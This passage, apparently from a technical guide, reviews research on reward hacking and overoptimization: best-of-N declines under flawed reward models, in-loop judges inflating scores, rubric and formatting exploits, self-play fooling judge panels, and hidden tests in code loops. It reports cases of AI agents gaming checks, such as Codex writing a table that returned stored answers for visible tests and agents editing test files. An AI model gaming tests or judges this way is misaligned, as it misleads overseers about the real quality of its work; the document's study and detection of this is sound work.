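In the table's invented example, half of all outputs are correct (quality 1) and half are wrong (quality 0). Each column shows the share of outputs at a given score that are correct. The errors have a scale of 1, except in the last column, where the errors for wrong outputs have a standard deviation of 1.5.

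| Score | Gaussian errors | Laplace errors | Heavy-tailed errors (Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom) | Gaussian errors, larger for wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% | 69% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 68% | 12% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 60% | under 0.1% |

With normal errors, the probability of an error falls faster and faster as the error grows, so a high score becomes more likely to come from high quality than from a large error. Q keeps rising and drawing more samples never lowers quality, which agrees with the earlier result for normally distributed noise. With Laplace errors, each additional unit of error reduces the probability by the same factor, so Q levels off and V(N) reaches a plateau.

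Heavy-tailed errors behave differently because an error of 10 is nearly as likely as an error of 9. An extreme score then carries almost no information about quality, and Q sinks back to the average of all outputs. V(N) eventually does the same, so if any N beats a random pick, some finite N is best. For the heavy-tailed column, Gui and colleagues calculate that the best N is 11. (Heavy tails also limit what a KL penalty can do, as a later section explains.)

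In the last column, the errors are Gaussian, but selection still does far worse than picking at random. At extreme scores, the spread of the errors matters more than the difference in quality between groups, so the group with the widest spread dominates the top of the ranking.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, estimate when this takeover happens. The highest of n Gaussian scores lies roughly σ√(2 log n) above their mean, where σ is their standard deviation. If correct answers have the higher mean but wrong answers have the larger spread, the highest wrong score catches up with the highest correct one at about:

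n* = exp[(difference in means)² ÷ (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)]

This is an approximate crossover point, which may differ from the best N. In the table's last column it is e², or about 7. If the standard deviation for wrong outputs were 1.25 instead of 1.5, it would be e⁸, or about 3,000. A peak can therefore exist in theory but lie beyond any N an operator would use.

Gui and colleagues checked the theory in simulations with up to 512 samples. Gaussian and Laplace errors that didn't depend on quality produced no confirmed decline in quality. Student's t errors with 6 or fewer degrees of freedom produced one at every tested level of correlation between proxy and quality. A better proxy only delayed the decline. With the heaviest tails, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak in quality only from 12 to 32 samples. When errors were larger for bad outputs, quality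 declined even with a proxy that had a rank accuracy of 83 percent.

### How often quality falls in practice

Gui and colleagues examined how common such declines are with real reward models, using a public collection of graded answers. The collection covers five tasks: mathematics, graduate-level science, general knowledge, Python programming and instruction following. Each task has about 500 prompts, with 32 answers per prompt written by four language models. They scored the answers with 13 reward models, giving 65 pairs of task and reward model. For each pair they calculated the tail excess, which is the share of correct answers among the four highest-scoring answers minus the share among all 32.

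The tail excess was negative in six pairs, all of them in Python programming.

| Reward model | Rank accuracy | Tail excess (points) | Best N | Accuracy lost between best N and N = 32 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 54% | −1.4 | 2 | 5.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51% | −2.8 | 2 | 4.3 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46% | −3.9 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Nemotron-340B | 48% | −6.8 | 1 | 7.6 |
| InternLM2-7B | 45% | −11.4 | 1 | 17.1 |
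| Starling-7B | 39% | −15.7 | 1 | 16.5 |

Only Eurus-7B showed a rise and fall in quality too large to attribute to chance, with a 95 percent interval of 1.8 to 10.0 points for the fall. For four of the six reward models, the best N was 1. These four lowered quality from the second sample onward, with no initial improvement, so capping N correctly means not using them at all.

The wrong programs near the top of these rankings looked polished. They were about 13 percent longer than other wrong programs and more likely to parse and to include a docstring (a built-in description of what a function does), but less likely to include examples or assertions. The tail excess also depended on which model wrote the programs. For Eurus-7B, it was +13.0 points on programs by Llama-3-8B and −12.7 points on programs by Claude 3 Haiku, so a cap chosen for one generator may be wrong for another.

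Gui and colleagues tested whether the tail excess could predict where a cap on N would help. They split the prompts for each pair into halves, chose the best N on one half and measured the gain over N = 32 on the other. Swapping the halves gave 130 trials, and in nine of them the cap brought a gain clearly above zero. The tail excess predicted these nine with an area under the ROC curve of 0.983. Rank accuracy reached 0.972, and the interval for the difference includes zero. All six flagged reward models had a rank accuracy close to or below 50 percent, so an ordinary benchmark would also have given reason to suspect them. The simulated proxy with 83 percent rank accuracy shows that a reward model can rank well on average and still have a bad tail, but this dataset contained no clear example. A third predictor, which measured the spread of the top scores and ignored correctness, reached only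 0.355, which is worse than guessing.

The actual policy applied a cap only when the tail excess was negative on the half used for choosing N. Compared with always using N = 32, it raised accuracy by 9.2 points in the six flagged pairs and by 0.85 points on average over all 65, so the flagged pairs account for essentially the whole improvement. A softer rule, which picks randomly from all 32 answers but favors high ranks, gained 9.2 points in the flagged pairs and 0.7 points on average overall. The evidence supports finding the bad pairs more than it supports fixing them with a hard cap.

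A separate experiment shows that a small change in the scorer's input can make accuracy decline as more answers are sampled. On 500 mathematics problems with 256 answers each, there was no confirmed decline when the Tulu-3 reward model received both the question and the answer. When it received only the answer, accuracy peaked at N = 4 and fell by 6.0 points by N = 256. When a placeholder replaced the question and the usual chat format was kept, the decline was only 0.8 points, which could be chance. The altered format is therefore a more likely cause than the missing question.

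Drawing more samples can also lower accuracy on non-programming tasks. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) sampled up to 512 answers per question from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and ranked them with an older reward model, OASST. Accuracy fell from a peak of 79.3 percent to 71.5 percent on GSM8K, which contains grade-school mathematics problems, and from 17.3 to 1.7 percent on BigBench-Hard, which contains difficult reasoning tasks. The larger number of samples and the older reward model could both explain why these declines are much larger than those on the non-programming tasks in the 65-pair study.

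Yu and colleagues also tested penalizing unusual outputs instead of limiting N. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. Its predictions are poor for unusual answers, so they subtracted a multiple of the prediction error from each answer's score. On GSM8K, accuracy at N = 512 rose to 81.1 percent, higher than any cap could have achieved with the original scores. On BigBench-Hard, it rose only to 11.0 percent, less than the 17.3 percent from capping N at the original peak. Ranking answers by the penalty alone reached 22.1 percent on BigBench-Hard, which suggests that the reward model contributed little on that task.

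### HedgeTune and Best-of-Poisson

HedgeTune, the method from Khalaf and colleagues, looks for the peak of V(N) directly. It requires a set of outputs with both proxy and gold scores. It converts the proxy scores to positions u and then solves for the N at which the slope of V(N) is zero:

∫₀¹ Q(u) (1 + N log u) u^(N−1) du = 0

In the worked example, the solution is N = 6.55, which rounds to 7. The method doesn't need the language model's probabilities and has to run only once per setup.

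Gold scores matter most near the top of the ranking, where they are scarce. In the worked example, a random sample of 100 outputs would contain only about two from the worthless top 2 percent, too few to measure Q there with any confidence. Khalaf and colleagues suggest that a stronger judge or a more expensive reward model could supply the gold scores. The method also assumes a single turning point. In the example with two, it could return the low point near N = 45 instead of the peak at N = 3, so an operator should plot V(N) before trusting the answer.

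HedgeTune can also tune two methods that select less rigidly. Soft best-of-N chooses randomly among the N samples, favoring those with higher proxy scores. A single parameter adjusts it from a uniform choice to always taking the highest scorer. If N is too large, lowering this parameter can recover some of the lost quality without changing N.

Best-of-Poisson draws one sample plus a Poisson-distributed number of others, with mean μ, and keeps the highest scorer. All the samples land below position u with probability u × e^(−μ(1−u)), so the winner's position has density (1 + μu) e^(−μ(1−u)). The resulting distribution is very close to the one with the highest average proxy score for a given KL divergence from the original model, which is impractical to sample from directly. When the two have the same average proxy score, their KL divergences differ by at most 0.007 nats.

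That efficiency concerns the proxy score and does not protect against a flawed proxy. In the worked example, the best setting of Best-of-Poisson draws about seven samples on average and reaches a quality of 0.732, slightly below the 0.744 from always drawing seven. The practical advantage of Best-of-Poisson is that μ can take any value, so an operator can adjust selection strength more finely than with whole numbers of samples.

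Khalaf and colleagues tested the methods with a 1.4-billion-parameter generator, 44-million-parameter proxy reward models, and a larger reward model as the gold standard. When the gold score rose and then fell, HedgeTune found settings near the peak. When the proxy conflicted with the gold score from the start, the best setting was no selection. They had 12,600 scored outputs for each of 800 prompts, far more than human raters could supply for most loops.

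### Budgets larger than the labeled pool

A pool of K graded outputs per prompt is enough to estimate V(N) for every N up to K. If j is an output's rank from the bottom, the chance that it ranks highest among N outputs drawn at random from the pool is C(j − 1, N − 1) ÷ C(K, N), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The average of the gold scores, weighted by these chances, estimates V(N).

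The pool cannot be used to certify any N larger than K. Suppose that one output in 10,000 is a worthless exploit with the highest possible score. A loop with N = 32 selects one 0.3 percent of the time, which would hardly alter the measured curve. With N = 10,000, it does so 63 percent of the time. A change to Q that affects only the top fraction δ of outputs can alter V(N) by at most the full range of quality multiplied by 1 − (1 − δ)^N. For any K, δ can be small enough that this difference is negligible up to K but quality can still collapse at larger N. Gui and colleagues use this argument to prove that even exact knowledge of the curve up to K does not rule out a later fall.

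Yano and colleagues provide a real example. They simulated best-of-N with several reward models, using 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairings of a language model with a mathematics or programming problem. The table shows accuracy with one reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B, on all problems and on those where reward hacking occurred.

| Samples (N) | All problems | Problems with reward hacking |
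|---|---|---|
| 32 | 32.6% | 15.8% |
| 256 | 35.1% | 16.3% |
| 1,024 | 36.1% | 15.1% |
| 8,192 | 37.3% | 3.7% |

A test that stopped at N = 32, as the 65-pair study did, or even at N = 256 would have missed the collapse. The collapse didn't show in the overall average at any N, because gains on other problems outweighed the losses. Three other reward models showed the same pattern. Declines were rare in the 65-pair study, but it measured averages over many prompts at small N, so it doesn't show how many individual prompts would get worse at larger N.

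Yano and colleagues also propose a stopping rule that needs no gold scores. After at least 32 samples, it fits two overlapping Gaussian distributions to the proxy scores for a problem and treats the group with the higher mean as the correct answers. If the lower group has the larger spread, the rule calculates n* and stops once the number of samples reaches it. The rule has to assume which group is correct because the earlier proof shows that exploitation cannot be detected from a training record alone. That assumption is often reasonable, but wrong answers had the higher mean score in 11 percent of the cases Yano and colleagues examined.

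With a planned budget of 8,192 samples, the rule reduced the number drawn by 21 to 32 percent across the four reward models. Overall accuracy changed by between -0.1 and +0.7 points, and at smaller budgets the rule lowered it by up to 0.4 points. On the problems with reward hacking, the rule raised final accuracy with the 1.7B reward model from 3.7 to 7.9 percent. A fixed cap of 32 samples would have kept accuracy on those problems at 15.8 percent but lowered overall accuracy by almost 5 points.

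## Judges kept outside the loop

Many loops produce essays, advice or plans, which can't be checked by running a test. Human raters can supply a gold score, but they are slow and expensive. Operators often use a held-out model judge instead, which rates the outputs without sending its ratings back to the loop and costs little enough to run every round. Its ratings help only if they fall when quality falls, which depends on what the judge is given and how much its mistakes overlap with those of the judge inside the loop.

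### What a held-out judge sees

A held-out judge usually receives the task, the scoring criteria and a single output. The operator withholds the earlier versions, the feedback that led to them, the round number and any other judge's ratings, and shows the judge outputs from different rounds in random order. A model judge also needs a new conversation for each output, because anything left from the previous one becomes part of its input. A held-out judge needs no record of the run, unlike the agents Wang and colleagues built to search training logs for the onset of exploitation.

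The held-out judge has to be kept out of decisions about which runs to keep, as well as out of the loop's feedback. An operator who launches twenty runs and keeps the one the judge rates highest is selecting partly for the judge's errors, so the judge's score then needs a separate check.

The same model can rate outputs both inside the loop, with the full history in its context, and outside it, one output at a time. A 2024 experiment compared the two setups.

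### The essay-editing experiment

Pan and colleagues started with 23 personal college application essays written by people. A language model acting as judge rated each essay from 1 to 10 on conventions (grammar and punctuation), depth, details and style, added an overall score, and suggested improvements. The same model, given a different prompt, acted as author and rewrote the essay. After five revisions, each essay had six versions, including the original.

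The researchers also varied whether the author and the judge each saw one or three previous rounds, which makes four combinations. With 23 essays in each combination, they obtained 92 series from GPT-3.5 and 92 from GPT-4.

An "offline" judge used the same model and rubric as the in-loop judge. It rated one essay at a time, and its scores had no influence on later versions. The researchers also hired 23 people with a humanities degree or a job teaching the humanities. Each essay received ratings from three of them on the same rubric, and nobody rated two versions from the same series.

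With GPT-3.5, the in-loop judge and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores. The in-loop scores then rose far above the human scores and leveled off, while the human scores fell at the last revision. The offline judge's scores stayed close to the human ones. Both judges were the same model applying the same rubric, so the inflation must have come from taking part in the loop, not from a general leniency toward essays.

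Across the four settings, the in-loop judge clearly overrated the essays when it and the author saw the same number of previous rounds, and by more with three rounds than with one. When the numbers differed, the gap between its scores and the human ones was not statistically significant. The amount of context can't explain this difference, because one role in the mismatched settings saw more rounds than either role did in the one-round setting, where the gap appeared. Pan and colleagues suggest that a shared history leads both roles to misread the rubric in the same way. They did not test that explanation directly, and with only 23 essays per setting, a moderate gap in the mismatched settings could have gone undetected.

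The overrating also depended on the criterion. Human and in-loop scores both kept rising only for conventions. On the other three criteria, human scores stopped improving after the first revision or fell in the last few.

GPT-4 showed a milder effect. Its scores for the middle versions were inflated, but human ratings were rising again by the end. Both models are now old, and the experiment never paired different models as author and judge, so the size of the effect in current systems is uncertain. Some later work with newer models suggests that a fresh context is not enough.

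### Finding the best round with inaccurate scores

*Agentic Explainable Artificial Intelligence (Agentic XAI) to Explore Better Explanations* (Yamaguchi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether model judges could find the point at which refinement stopped helping. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote advice for rice farmers from a statistical analysis of yields in 28 Japanese fields. In each of ten further rounds, it looked for gaps in the advice, wrote code for more analyses, and rewrote the advice with the results. Claude had no score to maximize, so the study doesn't test whether judges stay reliable when a loop optimizes against a similar judge.

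Twelve crop scientists and 14 models from five developers rated all 11 versions on seven criteria, scoring each from 1 to 7. They saw the versions in random order, without labels showing which round each came from, and each model worked in a fresh conversation. The table gives the average over the seven criteria.

| Raters | Round 0 | Highest score | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crop scientists | 3.68 | 4.91 (round 3) | 2.64 |
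| Model judges | 4.78 | 6.21 (round 4) | 5.18 |

The early rounds replaced vague advice on temperature and water with specific thresholds. Later versions were wordier and added economic reasoning, although the data had no economic variables. Even the crop scientists' marks for cost consideration rose until rounds 7 and 8, so unfounded content can also raise a human gold score if one of the criteria covers that kind of content.

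The model judges overrated the output on every criterion, by 1.4 to 2.3 points on average. But their scores peaked within one round of the experts' on all seven criteria and on the average of the seven.

This is possible because finding a peak only requires the judge to rank the outputs correctly. Constant leniency doesn't change the ranking, which is also why Yang and colleagues could ignore the size of the gap between their two judges. The ranking also stays the same if some judges are more lenient than others, or if a judge stretches or compresses the scale. An absolute rule, such as stopping once the advice scores 5, would need the judge's leniency and scale to be right too.

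Leniency matters when it changes during the run. If quality falls by 0.3 points between two rounds while leniency grows by 0.4, the score rises by 0.1 and the worse round ranks higher. Yamaguchi and colleagues describe the overrating as a large constant shift, but their averages show it growing from 1.10 points at round 0 to 2.54 at round 10. The experts put the final version 1.04 points below the original, whereas the models put it 0.40 points above, so the panel was wrong about whether ten rounds of refinement had done more good than harm. The panel still found the best round because the experts' scores fell by more than two points after it, but the same drift could have hidden a smaller decline.

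The judges also differed widely, which the panel's average hides. Gemini 3.0 Pro came within one round of the experts' peak on seven of the eight series. The worst judge, Claude Sonnet 4, did so on only one, while picking rounds at random would be expected to do so on two or three. Claude Sonnet 4 had also written the advice. It rated each version without the history of the loop, so a shared conversation cannot explain its poor result. It may have given higher ratings to the kind of output it tended to produce. A single set of ratings from one model is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to use the generator as its own held-out judge.

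Yamaguchi and colleagues recommend having experts rate one pilot run, keeping only the model judges whose scores peak where the experts' ratings do, and excluding models related to the generator. They have not validated this guidance. With 14 candidate judges and eight overlapping series, a judge could pass by luck, so those that pass should be tested on a second expert-rated run.

### New questions, same judge

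Testing on questions that training never used gives no protection against exploitation of the judge if the same judge marks the answers. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes one anomalous run out of 16 (four models, each trained with four reward mixtures). The run trained Qwen3-4B on HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, and GPT-4o decided the reward by comparing each response with a reference answer. GPT-4o also marked the model's responses to SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions outside the training data. The SimpleQA score stayed near 5 percent for about 400 steps, then rose to about 95 percent within a few hundred more.

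Su exposed the problem by searching the responses for the reference answer. On a fixed sample of 150 questions at the end of training, GPT-4o marked 31.3 percent of responses correct, but only 6.7 percent of all responses contained the reference answer. It was missing from about 40 of the 47 responses that GPT-4o had accepted. Before training, GPT-4o marked 5.3 percent correct and 8.0 percent contained the reference answer, so the judged score had risen sixfold with no gain in correct answers. Su does not explain why the final judged score on this sample was so much lower than the peak score.

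The responses had acquired headings, bullet points, bold text and invented sections of "key context". To test whether formatting alone could raise the score, Su asked GPT-4o to reformat responses from several versions of the model without changing their answers. Scores rose by 7 to 13 points for the versions that had not learned the exploit. The exploiting version gained 10 points on SimpleQA but lost 4 on HotpotQA, and it lost points on both when a different model did the reformatting. The results suggest a general bias toward structured text, if the reformatting left the answers unchanged.

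Repeating the ratings would not have helped, because the error was a consistent bias, not noise. Five passes over the same SimpleQA responses averaged 33.1 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points.

Su later switched to a short prompt for checking only whether the predicted and reference answers mean the same thing. The exploit hasn't reappeared in many further runs, which is encouraging but doesn't show that the new prompt was responsible, because 15 of the 16 original runs never developed the exploit either.

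### Different judges, same rubric

A held-out judge can miss a flaw in the criteria it shares with the training judge, even if it is stronger and comes from another developer. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated mistakes in applying a rubric from gaps in the rubric itself. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. The training judge was GPT-4o mini in some runs and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in others. A held-out panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers on the same criteria.

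Their main measure concentrates on what the model has just learned. Every 25 steps, it takes the criteria that the training judge has newly marked as met and asks how many of them the panel rejects:

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel members reject ÷ weight of all new credits

Yang and colleagues track a simpler quantity, the share of criteria that the training judge credits and the gold judge rejects, whether or not the credit is new. Counting only new credits keeps the model's original abilities from diluting the signal.

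| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

These rates are conservative, because a credit counts as wrong only if the whole panel rejects it. Results on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, were consistent with the panel's. The HealthBench score of the model trained with GPT-4o mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with GPT-OSS-120B improved until the end. The study also describes a warning signal that works without a judge, the self-internalization gap, which a later section explains.

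The training judges wrongly gave credit 53,447 times. Some of these answers met only part of a compound criterion. For others, the judge inferred a claim that the answer never made, or accepted a related topic in place of the specific point. GPT-4o mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of error types was nearly the same. A better judge's errors may well overlap, therefore, with those of the judge it is supposed to check.

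The second problem appeared even with the stronger training judge. On the medical task, the panel of three judge models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 percent of prompts when using the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4 percent when comparing overall quality without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

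The problem probably arose because about 90 percent of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, while less than 9 percent depended on verified correctness or on leaving something out. During training, the answers became longer and contained more claims, including more incorrect ones. HealthBench's scores did not reveal the problem because it also grades answers against a rubric.

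The rubric-free verdict may not be the right one. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the panel with human experts only on individual criteria, so nobody knows whether doctors would also prefer the original answers overall. They also trained each configuration only once. Still, asking the same judge for a verdict with and without the rubric takes little extra compute, and a widening disagreement between the two verdicts is a good reason to bring in human raters.

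### Panels and the errors they share

If one judge can be wrong, an obvious response is to use several. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and compared three ways of combining their scores:

- the mean
- the lowest score
- the mean minus a multiple of the variance

Suppose the five models score an output 2, 2, 2, 2 and 7. The mean is 3, so the one inflated score ranks this output above one that all five models score 2. Using the lowest score instead gives both outputs a 2, which removes the advantage. Subtracting half the variance from the mean penalizes the output for the disagreement. The variance is 4, so the result is 1.

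When the researchers reversed a quarter of the training labels, averaging still allowed over-optimization in best-of-N, but the other two rules prevented it for up to 12,500 samples. Preventing it in reinforcement learning also required a small KL penalty, one-twentieth of the size needed with a single reward model. These ensembles were part of the loop, and their reward models were small by today's standards, with at most 1.3 billion parameters. The same approach can also work for a held-out panel, where disagreement between judges is a reason to inspect an output more closely.

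Requiring several judges to agree works only when the judges make different mistakes. Suppose three judges each accept half of all wrong answers. If their errors are independent, all three accept a given wrong answer 12.5 percent of the time. But suppose half the wrong answers look convincing, and each judge independently accepts 90 percent of those and 10 percent of the rest. Each judge still accepts half of the wrong answers, but all three accept 36.5 percent of them. If the loop learns to make only convincing errors, that share rises to about 73 percent.

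In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) found a similar pattern in practice. Qwen3-4B answered grade-school mathematics problems, judged its own answers without seeing a reference, and learned to favor the kind of answer it had accepted. Zhou kept the model's accuracy low by suppressing step-by-step reasoning. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72 to 94 percent, while accuracy stayed at about 20 percent. A control run that rewarded matching the reference answer produced no such inflation.

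Zhou then gave the answers to other judges. The table shows the share of wrong answers that each judge accepted in one of the three training seeds.

| Judge | Before self-play | After self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the training judge) | 65% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma unanimously | 44% | 55% |

After self-play, the unanimous panel accepted 65 percent, averaged over all three seeds. The wrong answers it accepted had become shorter and were neatly structured, with errors in the arithmetic, so a check for length or decoration would not have caught them.

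Correlated errors explain only part of the panel's failure. The larger problem was that each judge accepted so many wrong answers on its own. Multiplying the three judges' acceptance rates for wrong answers after self-play gives 47 percent, so the panel would have accepted nearly half of them even if the judges' errors had been independent.

Zhou also put the panel inside the loop by rewarding only answers that all three judges accepted. The share of wrong answers the panel accepted rose from 41 to 73 percent. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which was larger than any of the three judges and not used in the reward, rose from 56 to 85 percent. Accuracy did not change, so an operator who relied on this held-out judge would have wrongly concluded that the answers had improved a lot.

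The danger is greatest when the generator is often wrong, because the pass rate can exceed accuracy by at most the share of wrong answers. A model that is right 80 percent of the time can't have a gap of more than 20 points. With step-by-step reasoning, accuracy was 76 to 88 percent, and the gap was only 9 to 13 points. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B as both generator and judge, scores inflated in only three of five runs.

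### Judging research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Unlike mathematics problems, which have right answers, this is a task on which even specialists often disagree. Experienced researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Estimated agreement between researchers was 53 percent before discussion and 68 percent afterward for judgments they felt strongly about. Keeping only pairs with scores at least two points apart on a five-point scale left 92 pairs and raised the estimate to 77 percent.

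The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60 percent of the pairs, with a margin of error of about 10 points. Almost all the models were statistically hard to distinguish from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of agents. Fable 5 did better, at 69 percent, on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different research questions. This higher score is of little use for a refinement loop, which compares versions of an answer to the same question.

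A reader commenting on *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had enough time to form a considered opinion. The reader estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and that Fable 5 used few tokens and had no web search. More effort might raise the scores, but it would also make a judge more expensive to run every round.

Models do much better when they can see results. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models designed a series of experiments on eight research tasks, and a separate coding agent ran each experiment and reported the outcome. Claude Opus 5.5 beat the best human attempts, with an estimated 2.3 times their compute efficiency (95 percent interval 1.15 to 4.37). A model that does research well with feedback may therefore still be poor at judging a proposal on paper.

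A weak judge can still detect a decline if its errors are random and the loop produces many outputs per round. Suppose every output in a later round is worse than its earlier counterpart. A judge that picks the better output 60 percent of the time needs about 200 pairs to have an 80 percent chance of showing the decline at the 5 percent significance level. A judge that is right 77 percent of the time needs about 25 pairs. More pairs do not help if the judge systematically prefers the later round's style. Consecutive versions are likely to be closer in quality than the pairs in TASTE, which would lower both judges' accuracy.

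### What makes a held-out judge informative

In Zhou's experiments, the order in which a judge worked mattered more than its size or developer. Even when told to recompute the solution before giving a verdict, Qwen3-4B accepted 71.9 percent of wrong answers in a sample of 128 questions. It accepted 1.2 percent when it had to write down its own answer before comparing the two, even though the candidate answer was visible throughout. Hiding the candidate answer until the judge had solved the problem worked about equally well.

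If a judge solves each problem independently and accepts only an exact match, it can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. Its rate of accepting wrong answers therefore can't exceed its own error rate on those problems, which was 7 percent for Qwen3-4B. The judge accepted wrong answers 71.9 percent of the time, which shows that the visible candidate was influencing its solution. An operator with reference answers for a small sample can apply the same test to any judge.

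The method requires a judge that can solve the problem. In a programming task, the judge selected one of 16 candidates. Having an 8-billion-parameter judge write its own solution first reduced the gap between pass rate and true success from 38 to 23 points. With a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the gap grew from 59 to 64 points. The method also needs answers that can be matched exactly, so it does not transfer directly to essays or advice.

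A reference answer gives the judge information that the generator cannot influence, but it helps only if the comparison is narrow. In Su's run, GPT-4o had the reference and still accepted responses that did not contain it. Comparing only the extracted final answer reduces the effect of formatting, and ordinary code can often make that comparison without a judge.

Where no reference exists, the operator has to rely on the held-out judge making different errors from the in-loop judge, and choosing a model from a different developer does not guarantee that. To check, human raters can grade outputs that the in-loop judge accepted and count how many of the bad ones the held-out judge also accepts. The sample should come from recent rounds, because a comparison made before the loop starts would miss shared errors that appear later. After self-play, all three judges in Zhou's panel accepted 255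 wrong answers that they had not unanimously accepted before. For 117 of these, none of the three had accepted the earlier answer.

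## Hidden tests and reserved data in code and research loops

Loops that write programs or train models can score their output by running it. This score can mislead because a test suite covers only part of what a program must do, and a validation set contains only a sample of the cases a model will face. The usual safeguard is to hide additional tests or data from the loop and record both the visible and hidden scores as it runs. If the visible score keeps rising and the hidden score does not, the loop has probably stopped making real improvements.

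Like a held-out judge, a hidden test stops providing a gold score once the loop uses it to choose between candidates. New cases of the same kind as the visible ones expose score gains that came from luck or memorization, but only tests closer to real use can show that the visible tests measured the wrong thing.

### Programs that pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gives coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a data parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agent receives a written specification and visible tests that each check one feature. The hidden tests combine the same features. For a database, separate visible tests check joining tables, grouping rows and filtering the groups, while a hidden test may run one query that does all three. The specification already requires these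 combinations, so a correct program passes both sets.

Most agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but their results on the hidden tests varied widely. Programs by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had a pass rate 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests than on the visible ones. The 90th-percentile gap between the two pass rates grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program, although length explained only about a fifth of the variation.

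In one search, OpenAI's agent Codex wrote a 7,900-line C compiler that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. Codex later produced a 2,900-line table that recognized the visible test programs and returned stored answers. The table passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and the search selected it because its visible score was higher. An operator who tracked the hidden score would have seen the drop and could have rolled back to the compiler.

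Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, the agent wrote separate code for each feature, and the pieces didn't work together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35 percent of the hidden ones.

Zhao and colleagues count any positive gap between the two pass rates as reward hacking. This is too broad for deciding when to stop, because combined features are harder to get right, so an honest program by a weak agent will also show a gap. As with other gold scores, whether the hidden score is rising or falling is a better guide than the size of the gap. In their step-by-step records, further search did not reliably close the gap, and the largest gaps often grew. Once the visible score is near its ceiling, a widening gap means the hidden score is falling.

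Zhao and colleagues got mixed results when they gave the agent additional visible tests that combined features. The gap on the database task shrank from 35 points to 9, but that task has only 11 hidden tests, so the improvement amounts to about three tests. The gap grew by 25 points on the C compiler task, which has 299 hidden tests, and barely moved on several other tasks.

Hidden tests can miss faults too. Zhao and colleagues also examined a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision with a standard suite of more than 900 test programs. The compiler passed that whole suite, 97.8 percent of the visible SpecBench tests, and 83.3 percent of the hidden ones. In nearly all the failures, it accepted invalid programs that it should have rejected. The standard suite does not test for such rejections, so the developers could have held back half of it as hidden tests and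 still missed the fault.

Hidden tests are also a poor way to identify cheating. In *EvilGenie* (2025), Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld gave agents programming problems in an environment where they could easily hardcode the expected answers or edit the test files. A language model judge was highly effective at spotting clear cases of cheating, and hidden tests improved detection only minimally, probably because solutions with genuine bugs also fail them. Telling cheating from bugs matters less for a stopping rule, since the visible score overstates the program's quality in both cases.

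### Visible gains over 100 steps

An earlier study by Zhao and colleagues, *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (2026), tracked the problem over time. Three language models, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5, each drove a 100-step loop that edited code, ran the visible evaluation and chose which version to develop next.

One set of tasks consisted of 43 GPU kernels from KernelBench, small programs that each carry out one operation of a neural network on a graphics processor. The visible score was the kernel's speed when it ran alone. The hidden score was the training speed of complete models that used the kernel. The other tasks were 10 problems from ALE-Bench, such as scheduling and packing, for which the agent had to write heuristics. Here the visible score came from a limited set of test cases and the hidden score from the full set.

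The study counted a run as reward hacking if it improved the visible score without improving the hidden one. This happened in 73.8 percent of KernelBench optimizations and 46.8 percent of ALE-Bench optimizations. On KernelBench, the share of tasks with a visible gain exceeded the share with a real gain by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and by 57.8 points after 100 steps. The abstract calls these two figures hacking rates, but the body describes them as differences between the shares. The researchers conclude that the early steps capture most of the legitimate gains and later steps increasingly select exploits.

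Some of these runs may not have exploited a flaw. If a kernel accounts for 2 percent of training time, doubling its speed shortens training by only 1 percent, and measurement noise could hide that gain. The study set no margin for noise, so it counted a kernel as a hack whenever training was no faster than before. The rates therefore measure how often visible gains failed to speed up training, whatever the reason.

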